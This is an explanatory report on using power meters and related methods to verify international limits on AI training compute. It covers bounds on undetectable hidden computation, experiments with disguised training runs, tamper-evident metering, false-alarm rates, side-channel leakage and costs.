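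How many unchecked chips would be too few to matter depends on the agreement's compute threshold. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the check covers 90% of them. At half their peak speed, the other 10,000 could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in 2.3 days. They would need almost eight months to reach the 10^26 operations set in the revoked US executive order.

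## Can power readings show how much computation was done?

To enforce a compute threshold, a verifier needs a count of operations. Baker and colleagues describe the obvious way to get one from a power meter, which is to add up the energy the chips used and multiply it by the number of operations they perform per joule. If $E$ is the energy spent on computing and $r$ the energy per operation, the count is

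$$C = \frac{E}{r}.$$

Many ordinary meters can measure $E$, but the clamped probes in the single-card experiments can't, because they miss the steady part of the current. Determining $r$ is harder.

When the operator cooperates, power draw can be predicted fairly accurately from the computation performed. The model in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) predicts an H100 server's power draw during training from the operations the server performs, with an average error of 11.5%. Estimates based on the manufacturer's rated power were off by 27–37%. A verifier has to estimate the computation from the power draw, without the operator's help.

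### What does one operation cost?

The power that a chip's circuits use for switching is roughly proportional to $aV^2f$, as explained earlier. If the chip completes $n$ operations per clock cycle, it performs $nf$ operations a second, and dividing one by the other gives

$$r \propto \frac{aV^2}{n}.$$

The clock speed $f$ cancels out. It still matters indirectly, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage.

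In a study separate from their work on data-centre rhythms, Kimpson and colleagues measured how far an operator could change $r$ on an A100. They used matrix multiplication because its operation count is known exactly. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $2n^3$ operations. They tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use.

| What the operator can change | Why it affects energy | Most expensive compared with cheapest |
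|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry per operation | 13.5 times |
| Data values | Circuits use energy when bits flip | 1.9 times |
| Where the data is stored | Fetching from main memory takes more energy than fetching from the chip's own memory | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | Energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

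The least energy per operation was 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for 8-bit multiplications of zeros, and the most was 19.5 picojoules, for operations in a 32-bit format. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a roughly 25-fold range. Because the range is so wide, an observer also can't identify training from the extra energy it uses per token.

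The small effect of memory use applies only to compute-bound work. In decode, memory would account for much more of the energy per operation.

Other researchers have also found that data values affect power. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and power varied by up to 67%. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which summarises this evidence, the chip was also about 4% slower with random values than with fixed ones. Each operation therefore took about 74% more energy. In a later experiment by Gregersen and colleagues, also summarised there, data values changed power by almost 40% while the running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so timing the work would not have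 revealed the difference.

### How much computation can the meter miss?

Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a single number, $\beta$. It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the meter readings, as a fraction of what the machine could do running at full speed in the declared number format the whole time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an operator could hide up to a tenth of that maximum.

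The analysis assumes that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the operator cannot tamper with it. It also assumes that the declared computation really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm by other means. Under these assumptions, two things limit the hidden work.

**Energy.** Suppose the operator declares $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations. The verifier knows only that each one costs between $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ joules. It is also unsure of the overhead, the energy that the machine uses for everything other than computing, by an amount $\Delta E_0$. An honest operator might have had expensive data and a high overhead, so the verifier cannot object to an energy total that is consistent with both. A dishonest operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low, and have this much energy to spare:

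$$(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0.$$

If the cheapest hidden operation costs $r_{\text{cov}}$, dividing by $r_{\text{cov}}$ gives the number of hidden operations this energy can pay for. Let $C_{\max}$ be the machine's capacity over the period, and $h = C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\max}$ the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. As a fraction of capacity, the energy limit is

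$$sh + b, \qquad s = \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}}.$$

**Capacity.** The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which is at most a share $1-h$ of the total. If the hidden work uses a format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

$$\gamma(1-h).$$

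The operator has to stay within both limits. More declared work gives it more energy to spare but less free time, so it can hide the most where the two limits are equal. Setting $sh + b = \gamma(1-h)$ gives

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

Kimpson and colleagues then measured each quantity on an A100, with declared work in a 16-bit format and hidden work in an 8-bit one. They assumed that the verifier could confirm the declared format, which removes the largest source of uncertainty. Under that assumption, each declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

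To price the hidden work, they added varying amounts of it to a fixed ten-second schedule and recorded how much the energy rose. Each extra operation cost about 0.53 picojoules, and they used 0.51 to allow for measurement error. For the overhead, they compared idle cards in different states. A cold card drew 63 watts, while one that had just finished heavy work drew 96. With a 5% allowance for error at each end, the range is 41.2 watts wide. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit one, so $\gamma$ is 2. The other two values are

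$$s = \frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51} = 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2\ \text{W}}{0.51\ \text{pJ} \times 312\ \text{trillion/s}} = 0.26,$$

which gives

$$\beta^* = 2 \times \frac{2.14+0.26}{2.14+2} = 1.16.$$

The operator can hide about 361 trillion operations a second when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Running the declared work on less power saves up to 143 watts, and keeping the overhead low saves another 41. These savings are enough to power the hidden operations, which would also fill the remaining 58% of the time. The meter therefore cannot rule out this hidden work, even though it is more than the whole machine could do in the declared format.

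$\beta^*$ exceeds 1 only because the hidden work runs in a faster format. If it has to use the same 16-bit format, $\beta^*$ falls to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable when the concern is frontier training, because they do not think 8-bit integers are viable for it. The restriction is harder to justify on newer chips, which also have 8-bit floating-point formats. In MIRI's draft treaty, the estimate of how long 16 H100s would take to reach the treaty's limits is already based on 8-bit arithmetic.

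Using the published peak speeds also favors the operator, because real programs do not reach them. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues achieved in their tests, $\beta^*$ is 0.91.

Measuring for longer averages out a meter's random errors, but it does not reduce $\beta$, because the spare energy grows in proportion to the declared work. After a month, the verifier is proportionally as unsure about the month's total as it was about the first hour's.

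### Hiding work from an energy total

The calculation assumes that the operator can minimize the energy needed for declared work, overhead and hidden work all at once. A real chip might not allow that combination, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much work they could actually hide.

Another A100 test compared pairs of ten-second runs. In the honest run, the card performed a set number of declared multiplications on data that takes more energy to multiply, then idled. In the cheating run, it performed the same number on data that takes less energy and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. The verifier would accept the cheating run if its energy use stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations. In the pair with the least declared work, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9%.

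| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Hidden work that passed the test |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

In each case, the card did almost twice as much hidden work as declared work. The largest result only just passed, because the repeat that used the most electricity came within 0.9% of the threshold.

The true maximum for this kind of verifier must be at least 0.41, because Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hides that much. The figure of 1.16 is a worst-case bound that no known schedule reaches. At the utilisation of the largest test, the formula gives a bound of 0.72, well above the 0.41 they achieved. One reason for the gap is that the cheating run takes longer than the formula assumes, and above a utilisation of about 0.24 it no longer fits into ten seconds.

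The true maximum might exceed the worst-case figure of 1.16. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed on their computing platform, so their measurements cover only a narrow range of clock speeds and voltages. An operator free to lower the voltage could run its declared work, and perhaps its hidden work too, with less energy than in any of their tests.

The demonstration may also understate how hard it is to hide useful work. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured layers of a real language model, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy used for 0.41 of a machine's hidden work would be enough for only about 0.09.

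The declared work is also artificial. An operator that really serves a chatbot has limited control over the numbers its model processes. In the A100 tests, random values chosen to imitate those in real models used about as much energy as the most energy-intensive values. Such an operator would already be near the top of the declared range, so it could save little energy by changing its data. It would have to save energy in other ways, such as by lowering the voltage.

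### What would reduce the uncertainty?

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far $\beta^*$ would fall if the verifier had more information or could rule out some of the operator's options. Each row of the table also includes the assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added information or assumption | $\beta^*$ | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has a meter and checks the declared number format | 1.16 | Another method confirms that the declared work ran in that format |
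| The verifier observes the clock speed and memory use | No figure | No deployable method exists yet |
| The verifier reruns the declared work | 0.34 | The rerun uses nearly the same energy per operation as the original |
| Hidden work costs as much as the measured layers of a real model | 0.071 | The operator has no cheaper way to do useful work |
| The card has the overhead of one in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | The card stays busy throughout |

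**Observing the clock.** The most important condition is knowing the chip's clock speed, which largely determines the voltage but doesn't show up on a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to find it. The chip could report its clock speed through a protected channel, the facility could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the faint radio signal that a circuit gives off at the frequency at which it switches. None of these is ready for use. This is also the one condition for which they give no figure, partly because they had not been able to measure the effect of voltage.

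**Rerunning the work.** If the verifier runs the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, it can measure the energy per operation directly. This narrows the uncertainty from the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which gives a $\beta^*$ of 0.34. They based this on three more A100s, whose measurements agreed to within 2–3%. A different kind of chip, other firmware or better cooling could produce a larger difference. They suggest 0.2 picojoules for chips from different manufacturers, which gives a $\beta^*$ of about 0.54.

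Rerunning the work helps a verifier very little if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed. The verifier might measure 2.19 picojoules per operation on its own chips while the operator runs the same work at a lower voltage, using two thirds of that energy. The operator would then have about 0.73 picojoules to spare on every declared operation, and $\beta^*$ would be close to 1. The figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 depend on knowing the clock speed, so no verifier could achieve them today.

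**Energy used by useful work.** The largest remaining reduction in $\beta^*$ comes from assuming that the operator's hidden work is useful. No declaration covers hidden work, so a strict verifier has to assume that it uses as little energy per operation as the hardware allows. But the operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which train nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, on real text in a mostly 8-bit format. Two versions used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. Assuming 2.53, to allow for error in the lower figure, reduces $\beta^*$ from 0.34 to 0.071.

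The researchers say that 2.53 picojoules is not a minimum for all useful computation, and their other results suggest that it is too high. Even their most energy-intensive 16-bit multiplications used only 2.19 picojoules, including the card's baseline power. Applying the same ratio between low-energy and high-energy data gives about 1.5 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of realistic values. With that figure, the formula gives a $\beta^*$ of about 0.12, so an operator with very efficient software might hide more than 0.071, though still much less than 0.34. The researchers ran only a forward pass through the layers, so the energy used by a hidden training step remains unmeasured.

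The last reduction, to a $\beta^*$ of 0.059, is small. It comes from excluding the coldest states, because a card that is working throughout cannot have the overhead of a cold one. This narrows the uncertainty in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, but overhead still accounts for about 70% of $\beta^*$. A trustworthy reading of overhead would reduce $\beta^*$ to about 0.03, so a sensor for idle power may be a better investment than further work on how much energy operations use.

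### How would a verifier rerun the declared work?

Rerunning the declared work shows how much energy it should use and checks that the work really ran, which the calculation of $\beta$ assumes. The operator must make its models and data available for the rerun, and these are often its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on small clusters that both sides physically secure and trust. MIRI's scheme of random checks on committed records needs no chip that both sides trust. The verifier holds only cryptographic fingerprints of the records. The operator enters each sampled record into an isolated computing environment, which releases only the result the two sides agreed on beforehand.

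To confirm that the declared work ran, the verifier has to reproduce the operator's results. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs often change the order to save time. Baker and colleagues think the problem is solvable for inference if the operator records its random seeds and keeps requests in the same batches, and if both sides use integer arithmetic or software that adds numbers in a fixed order. Estimating energy alone doesn't require an exact match, since tiny rounding differences should barely affect the power.

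The verifier can rerun only a sample, so it also has to assume that the sample is typical. A month of chatbot traffic, for instance, includes busy and quiet periods, and energy use per operation differs between them. A random sample is more likely to be typical than a set of jobs chosen by the operator.

### Counting chip-hours instead of joules

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the energy per operation altogether. The verifier would use a meter only to record how many hours each chip was active, then check whether the declared work explains those hours. The number it explains is

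$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times u},$$

where $u$ is utilisation, the share of peak speed that efficient software would achieve.

Suppose an operator keeps 400 H100s active for 30 days, or 288,000 chip-hours, and declares $5 \times 10^{23}$ training operations. At 50% utilisation, the declared work would take about 281,000 chip-hours, or 97% of the total. If the operator had secretly achieved 60%, the same work would have taken only 234,000. The operator could have used the 47,000 chip-hours saved for about $10^{23}$ hidden operations, a fifth of the declared amount.

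The verifier therefore has to assume that the operator's software is as efficient as possible. This is unfair to an honest operator with ordinary software, because some of its chip-hours would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose helping such operators improve their software. Training commonly reaches 50% utilisation already, so the possible gain there is limited. But utilisation across all AI workloads ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and inference often has low utilisation for good reasons, such as giving customers quick answers. The method would probably work better for a site declaring one large training run than for one declaring a chatbot service.

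A power-based count could also make an honest training run appear larger than declared. Chips sometimes repeat a calculation, especially in the backward pass, because that is faster than storing the result and fetching it again. The energy total includes these repeated operations, while a count based on the model's design leaves them out. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much repetition an operator may use, although banning it entirely would make training substantially less efficient.

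### Experiments that estimate training operations

In 2026, a research fellow built two small systems that estimate the operations in a training run from hardware readings. Their results look much better than one would expect from the $\beta$ figures, mainly because the systems depend on stronger assumptions about the operator.

The first system used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from NVIDIA. The researcher trained small language models on random tokens and recorded the power draw and how busy the memory was. The estimator subtracts the energy the board would use anyway and an allowance for moving data, then divides the remainder by a calibrated energy per operation. After calibration on 14 training configurations, it estimated the operations in another seven. Over 200 random splits of the same 21 configurations, the average error was 4.5%, though 59% of the splits included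 at least one error above 10%.

The second system used two V100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, connected by NVIDIA's fast NVLink. The researcher recorded each of 88 configurations ten times, using 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The researcher tried several estimators and again tested them on configurations left out of the calibration.

| Readings and method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs, with a simple formula | 15.1% |
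| Power alone, with a simple formula | 12.9% |
| All three readings, with a small neural network | 10.4% |

With the simple formula, the extra readings made the estimates slightly worse. This is encouraging for outside metering, since a verifier can measure power without tapping the connections between chips. But the result probably also reflects how similar the workloads were. Every run used the same number format and the same kind of random text on the same two cards, so the energy per operation could not vary much, and dividing total energy by a fixed amount per operation should work.

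The researcher kept only runs in which each GPU was active at least 80% of the time, reasoning that a developer would want to use its chips fully. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), however, GPU utilisation measures the share of time a chip is running any program, not how much of its arithmetic capacity the program uses. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory can therefore pass the test, even though it would use much more energy per operation than a chip on a compute-bound run.

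The V100 experiment also included an operator who tried to make the estimate too low. This operator controlled the GPUs and knew roughly how the estimator worked, but could not alter the readings or use more than twice the normal GPU time. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations would appear to be just within a limit of $10^{24}$.

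Unusually large batches were the most effective way to mislead the estimator, probably because they let the chip do more arithmetic for the same baseline power. The neural network was the most accurate method when no one was trying to mislead it, but it was also the easiest to mislead. Pausing training for six seconds at three points made the monitoring program count one run as four jobs. A verifier could avoid this miscount by adding up all the computation at a site, but it would then need another way to tell which operations belonged to which model.

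Limiting each GPU's power, even to 100 watts, did not affect the error. This is surprising because a lower limit should reduce the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. Other researchers would need to repeat the test before a verifier could rely on the result.

The operator in this experiment did not change the number format, choose unusual data or mix training with other work. The estimator also had no declared workload to check and treated everything it detected as training. The median error of 10.4% therefore measures the method's accuracy on a known type of training run, not $\beta$, which is how much computation of any type an operator might hide. One researcher played both the verifier and the operator, so an independent team might find better disguises.

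### From single cards to a whole site

All the measurements behind the $\beta$ figures come from individual A100s. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from each card's own counter, which a verifier could not trust. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% it gives for the power readings of much older chips. An external meter would have its own errors and would also pick up conversion losses and perhaps cooling, which would make the overhead less certain and so increase $\beta$.

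An operator with many chips can also choose which chips run which jobs. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers, where each server's power reading is consistent with two different jobs. The reading on the first server could mean 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the reading on the second could mean 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator could declare job A on the first server and job B on the second, for a total of 200 operations, while really running the reverse and performing 400. The verifier could reject any declaration that assigns jobs this inefficiently. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their formula to many chips and leave this as an open question.

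If the single-card figures did hold for every chip, a site with 10,000 A100s could hide the following amounts of computation:

| $\beta^*$ | Time to hide $10^{24}$ operations | Time to hide $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3 days | 11 months |
| 0.34 | 11 days | 3 years |
| 0.059 | 9 weeks | 17 years |

With the lowest value, metering would be precise enough to enforce a limit of $10^{26}$ operations at such a site, but not the $10^{24}$ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The operator could hide $10^{22}$ operations, the draft's threshold for approval, in about 15 hours.

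## What would it take to install and run such meters in existing data centres?

Both 2026 probe studies measured a single card in a laboratory, where nobody tried to interfere with the sensor. At a working data centre, a verifier would have to fit meters to thousands of chips that it doesn't own, protect the meters from tampering for years, and convince the operator that they aren't spying equipment.

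Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could retrofit external sensors to existing chips, but that operators will probably be able to get around them until researchers solve several open problems. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, classifies rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme in the report needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked, to run analyses without exposing secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought the signature check could be ready in under two years.

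The reports differ on how many sites verification would cover. Baker and colleagues consider only operators that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, so verification has to reach small data centres too. Baker and colleagues also consider external sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That probably means the early years of an agreement, before more efficient training makes even that share dangerous.

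### How many meters would a site need?

Baker and colleagues describe several positions for a meter. At a site with 10,000 chips, the choice changes the number of meters enormously.

| Position | Meters needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Building input | A few | Standard electricity meters |
| Rack of 72 chips | 139 | One meter on each rack's supply |
| Server with 8 chips | 1,250 | A meter on the power distribution unit that feeds each server |
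| Single chip | 10,000 | A part between each chip and its power supply, which may require a new server design |

Measuring closer to the chip gives a more accurate estimate of computation, because the verifier does not have to subtract the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling. But it also takes far more equipment. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so putting a sensor on each chip would mean making and installing millions of them.

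The operator would have to let inspectors in to install the meters and again to check them, and accept downtime wherever a meter goes inside a server. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a probe like theirs would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. For a signature check, the operator would also have to give inspectors temporary access to its normal workloads.

### How would both sides trust the meter?

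The verifier needs to know that nobody has altered the meter. Baker and colleagues suggest buying parts from suppliers the verifier trusts, putting the meter in a tamper-evident enclosure, and watching it with cameras. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone opens it, so inspectors have to check it in person. A tamper-proof enclosure would resist being opened, but is much harder to build.

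MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes one such seal. The manufacturer sets the electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles, and inspectors record where the particles lie. Cutting the resin open would disturb the pattern. The seal doesn't protect against tampering at the factory.

Inspectors don't have to check every meter on every visit. If an operator has tampered with a share $p$ of the meters and inspectors check $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one is

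$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

provided that each check finds any tampering that is there. With 2% of a large number of meters altered, checking 150 gives a 95% chance. Random checks work less well when there are few meters. If an operator has altered one rack meter out of 139, a visit that covers 20 of them has a 14% chance of finding it. Monthly visits would raise that to 84% over a year. An operator that can't afford to be caught even once might find those odds unacceptable, but a state close to finishing a secret run might not.

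The operator, by contrast, worries that the meter contains a hidden radio or a way to sabotage the servers. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published design. The operator could watch the meters being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

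These precautions make the system slower. Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training within seconds, but that speed doesn't help if somebody reads the log only once a month. A monthly reading might still be soon enough for a run that lasts several months, but it would be far too late for a 10^24-operation run that takes two days on 10,000 chips, unless the agreement has a penalty that still works after the model has been trained.

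### What if power or chips bypass the meter?

A seal protects the readings but doesn't ensure that they are complete. If a second cable, a battery or a generator also feeds the chips, even an accurate meter will record too little power. An operator could run whole racks on unmetered power, or use it for only part of a chip's supply so that the metered part looks like permitted work.

Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and to compare the meter's readings with the site's electrical equipment, cooling and heat output. The comparison with heat works because nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. If water carries it away, the power is

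$$P = c\,m\,\Delta T,$$

where $m$ is the mass of water flowing past each second, $\Delta T$ is how much the water warms up, and $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4,190 joules. A 120-kilowatt rack would warm a flow of 2.9 litres a second by 10°C. A second, unmetered rack on the same flow would double the rise, which inspectors could hardly miss. One extra 600-watt card would add 0.05°C, which normal variation would probably hide. Heat measurements are therefore a good check for hidden racks but a poor one for hidden cards.

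A verifier also needs a complete list of the chips. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-forge identity numbers. They acknowledge that chips already sold are a problem, because their owners would have to prove where those chips are. MIRI thinks inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centres to count chips, since this needs no new technology.

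Small gaps in the list matter. If 1% of 1.5 million H100s were missing from it, those 15,000 chips, running at half their peak speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half and 10^26 in about five months, without meters at the declared sites recording anything unusual.

### How many false alarms would a large site produce?

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one card. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce

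$$10{,}000 \times \frac{24}{8.8} \approx 27{,}000$$

false alarms a day. If each took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty around the clock.

This extrapolation is crude, mostly because it is based on one event. If false alarms occur at random, a single alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with anything from about 700 to 150,000 a day across the site. The alarm also came from an idle card, and Kimpson's upper limit for decode would mean 1.5 million false alarms a day if every chip were serving customers. Alarms at a real site would not be independent either. A software update might set off thousands of monitors at once, and inspectors could resolve them all with one explanation.

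A verifier looking for large training runs could add up how long each chip's monitor spends in alarm and investigate only chips that exceed 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes. Kimpson's idle card was in false alarm for at most about 0.1% of the time, so false alarms alone should push few chips to that limit if others behave similarly. But the operator could train on every chip for 14 minutes a day without triggering an investigation. Across 10,000 H100s, that equals 100 chips training all day, which would take almost eight months to perform 10^24 operations. The rule would be acceptable for enforcing a limit of 10^26, but quite weak for the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22, which the same chips would reach in a little over two days.

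Using fewer meters also reduces false alarms. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the tracker for data-centre power raised three false alarms in 2,000 site-days. At that rate, a single meter at the building input would raise a false alarm about once every two years, while meters on each of 139 racks would together raise one about every five days. Both figures assume that the verifier restarts the test each day and that real inference resembles the simulation. However, the tracker detects only synchronised training.

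A third possibility is to analyse only a random sample of chips. If hidden training occupies 5% of the chips, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one chip used for it, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 27,000 to about 270. But an operator that could tell which chips the verifier had chosen would train on the others, so every chip would need an identical sealed box. Sampling therefore saves inspectors' time but not equipment.

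### What could the readings reveal about the operator's models?

Emissions from chips can reveal trade secrets. Mixture-of-experts models may be especially exposed because they send each token through only a few of their component networks, called experts. A project description from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, gives the example of using radio signals, sound or power fluctuations to work out which experts a model used, and then guessing the tokens it produced.

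A faster meter can reveal more. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which MIRI uses to limit secret communication out of a data centre, gives the most information a noisy signal can carry each second:

$$C = B\log_2(1+\text{SNR}).$$

Here $B$ is the range of frequencies the meter records and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. A meter that takes two readings a second covers frequencies up to 1 Hz and can receive at most 6.7 bits a second. A probe that covers frequencies up to 20,000 Hz can receive at most 133,000 bits a second. A spy could plant software that transmits a model's weights by varying the power draw. Sending an 8-bit model with 70 billion weights this way would take at least 49 days with the fast probe and about 2,700 years with the slow meter. Ordinary work leaks much less because it isn't designed to transmit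 anything.

Even slow readings can be commercially sensitive, because they could show when a company starts a large training run, how long each step takes, and how customer demand changes during the day.

Lowering the probe's sampling rate would only partly protect the operator, because the slow fluctuations that best distinguish training from inference probably overlap with the repeating pattern of a model's layers. A filter that hid the layers could therefore also hide the evidence of training.

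A better option is to analyse the readings inside the sealed meter and release only the result. At Kimpson's sampling rate, a probe produces about 35 gigabytes of raw data per card per day, while one yes-or-no answer every five minutes adds up to 288 bits a day. The operator can check that nothing else leaves the site, but the verifier can no longer test old recordings with a better detector later.

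The small clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for rerunning declared work could also store and analyse raw recordings. The verifier would provide and guard the computers, and the operator would control the building around them and everything that left it, so neither side would have to trust the other completely.

### What would other methods add to a power meter?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into tasks. A power meter helps mainly with one of them, checking that known chips do no undeclared work. It can't confirm that the declared work produced the results the operator claims, or find chips at an undeclared site.

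**Network taps** copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Sending answers to customers takes little bandwidth. MIRI estimates that a group of racks needs less than 10 gigabits a second even at thousands of tokens a second per GPU, whereas ordinary training across such groups needs far more. A tap could also count the tokens a service sends to customers, and detect new weights arriving at chips that are generating answers for reinforcement learning rather than for customers.

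The most thorough network taps have to intercept traffic between individual chips, which would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. They also need unencrypted data or the operator's keys. Taps further from the chips miss training that stays inside one server or rack, which a power meter might still detect.

Re-execution checks the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that it also greatly reduces the room for hidden work if the verifier knows the clock speed. An operator could respond by exaggerating its declared work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this: claiming the same job several times, adding useless calculations to the submitted code without running them, or declaring answers that take little compute to predict without running the model. They suggest searching for duplicate jobs, examining the code for unnecessary work, and asking for intermediate results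 from inside the model. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to detect.

**Inspections and staff interviews** can reveal physical gaps in the metering, such as an unmetered cable. An engineer who maintains the building may know about such a cable even without knowing what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues propose that operators regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, so that a visit does not mark anyone out as a whistleblower. Interviews need little new technology, but a state might defeat them by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little.

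Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. A second power meter of the same design adds little if the operator can fool both by disguising its power draw in the same way. With a network tap added, the operator would also have to disguise its data traffic, and the two disguises may conflict.

### What would it cost, and who is building equipment?

None of these proposals gives a full price for metering a data centre, but the parts list for Rahman's project on Manifund gives prices for some components. It lists a Rogowski coil at $150, magnetic sensors at $5 each, a thermal camera at $400, and a converter that digitises several sensors at $200. The coil's price is 0.5% of the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, and 10,000 coils would cost $1.5 million. These prices are for laboratory parts and leave out sealed enclosures, installation, calibration and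 staff to answer alarms, which may well cost more than the sensors.

MIRI estimates the cost of a related job, enclosing racks to block secret communication that would bypass network taps. Materials for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the hardware inside. The range is wide mainly because of uncertainty about power filters, which would stop chips from sending data out through their supply cables. The filters also remove fast signals, so a probe that needs those signals would have to sit between the filter and the chips. The estimate excludes guards, and taking ten racks apart to search for hidden devices could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment each time. MIRI has not built a prototype, and expects that states would want to build one and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

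Even with these additions, retrofitting looks cheap compared to replacing chips with more secure ones. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Most of the 2026 work uses very little equipment. Amodo Design hosts GPUs fitted with sensors on a platform called Side Channel Cloud, and both probe studies used an H200 there. This made their results easier to compare, but it means the evidence comes from one laboratory's equipment. MATS fellows working with Kulp's organisation, Intelligence Security Laboratories, can use the same platform to study information leaks from GPUs, network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment. Earlier fellows worked on keeping logs for verification without exposing private data.

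Rahman's project is cheaper, with parts costing about $13,000, mostly for computers. Rahman plans the experiments and a research fellow is building the equipment. The project could show whether heat, sound and magnetic fields reveal training even if software readings are manipulated to hide it, but its six consumer cards can't reproduce the synchronised power swings of a large cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan a test on several data-centre GPUs with an external meter, but they did not yet have the hardware in October 2026.

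Researchers have not agreed on a common way to measure power use. Sampling rates in the single-card studies range from one reading a second to about 10 million, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the workload or the instrument. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties share a single meter design, which would remove much of this uncertainty. For facility meters, Kimpson and colleagues' minimum specification could be a first draft of a standard, but a usable standard would also have to specify filtering, calibration and a set of permitted workloads for testing false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilots with AI companies and a public contest to defeat the equipment, perhaps run by the US standards agency NIST.
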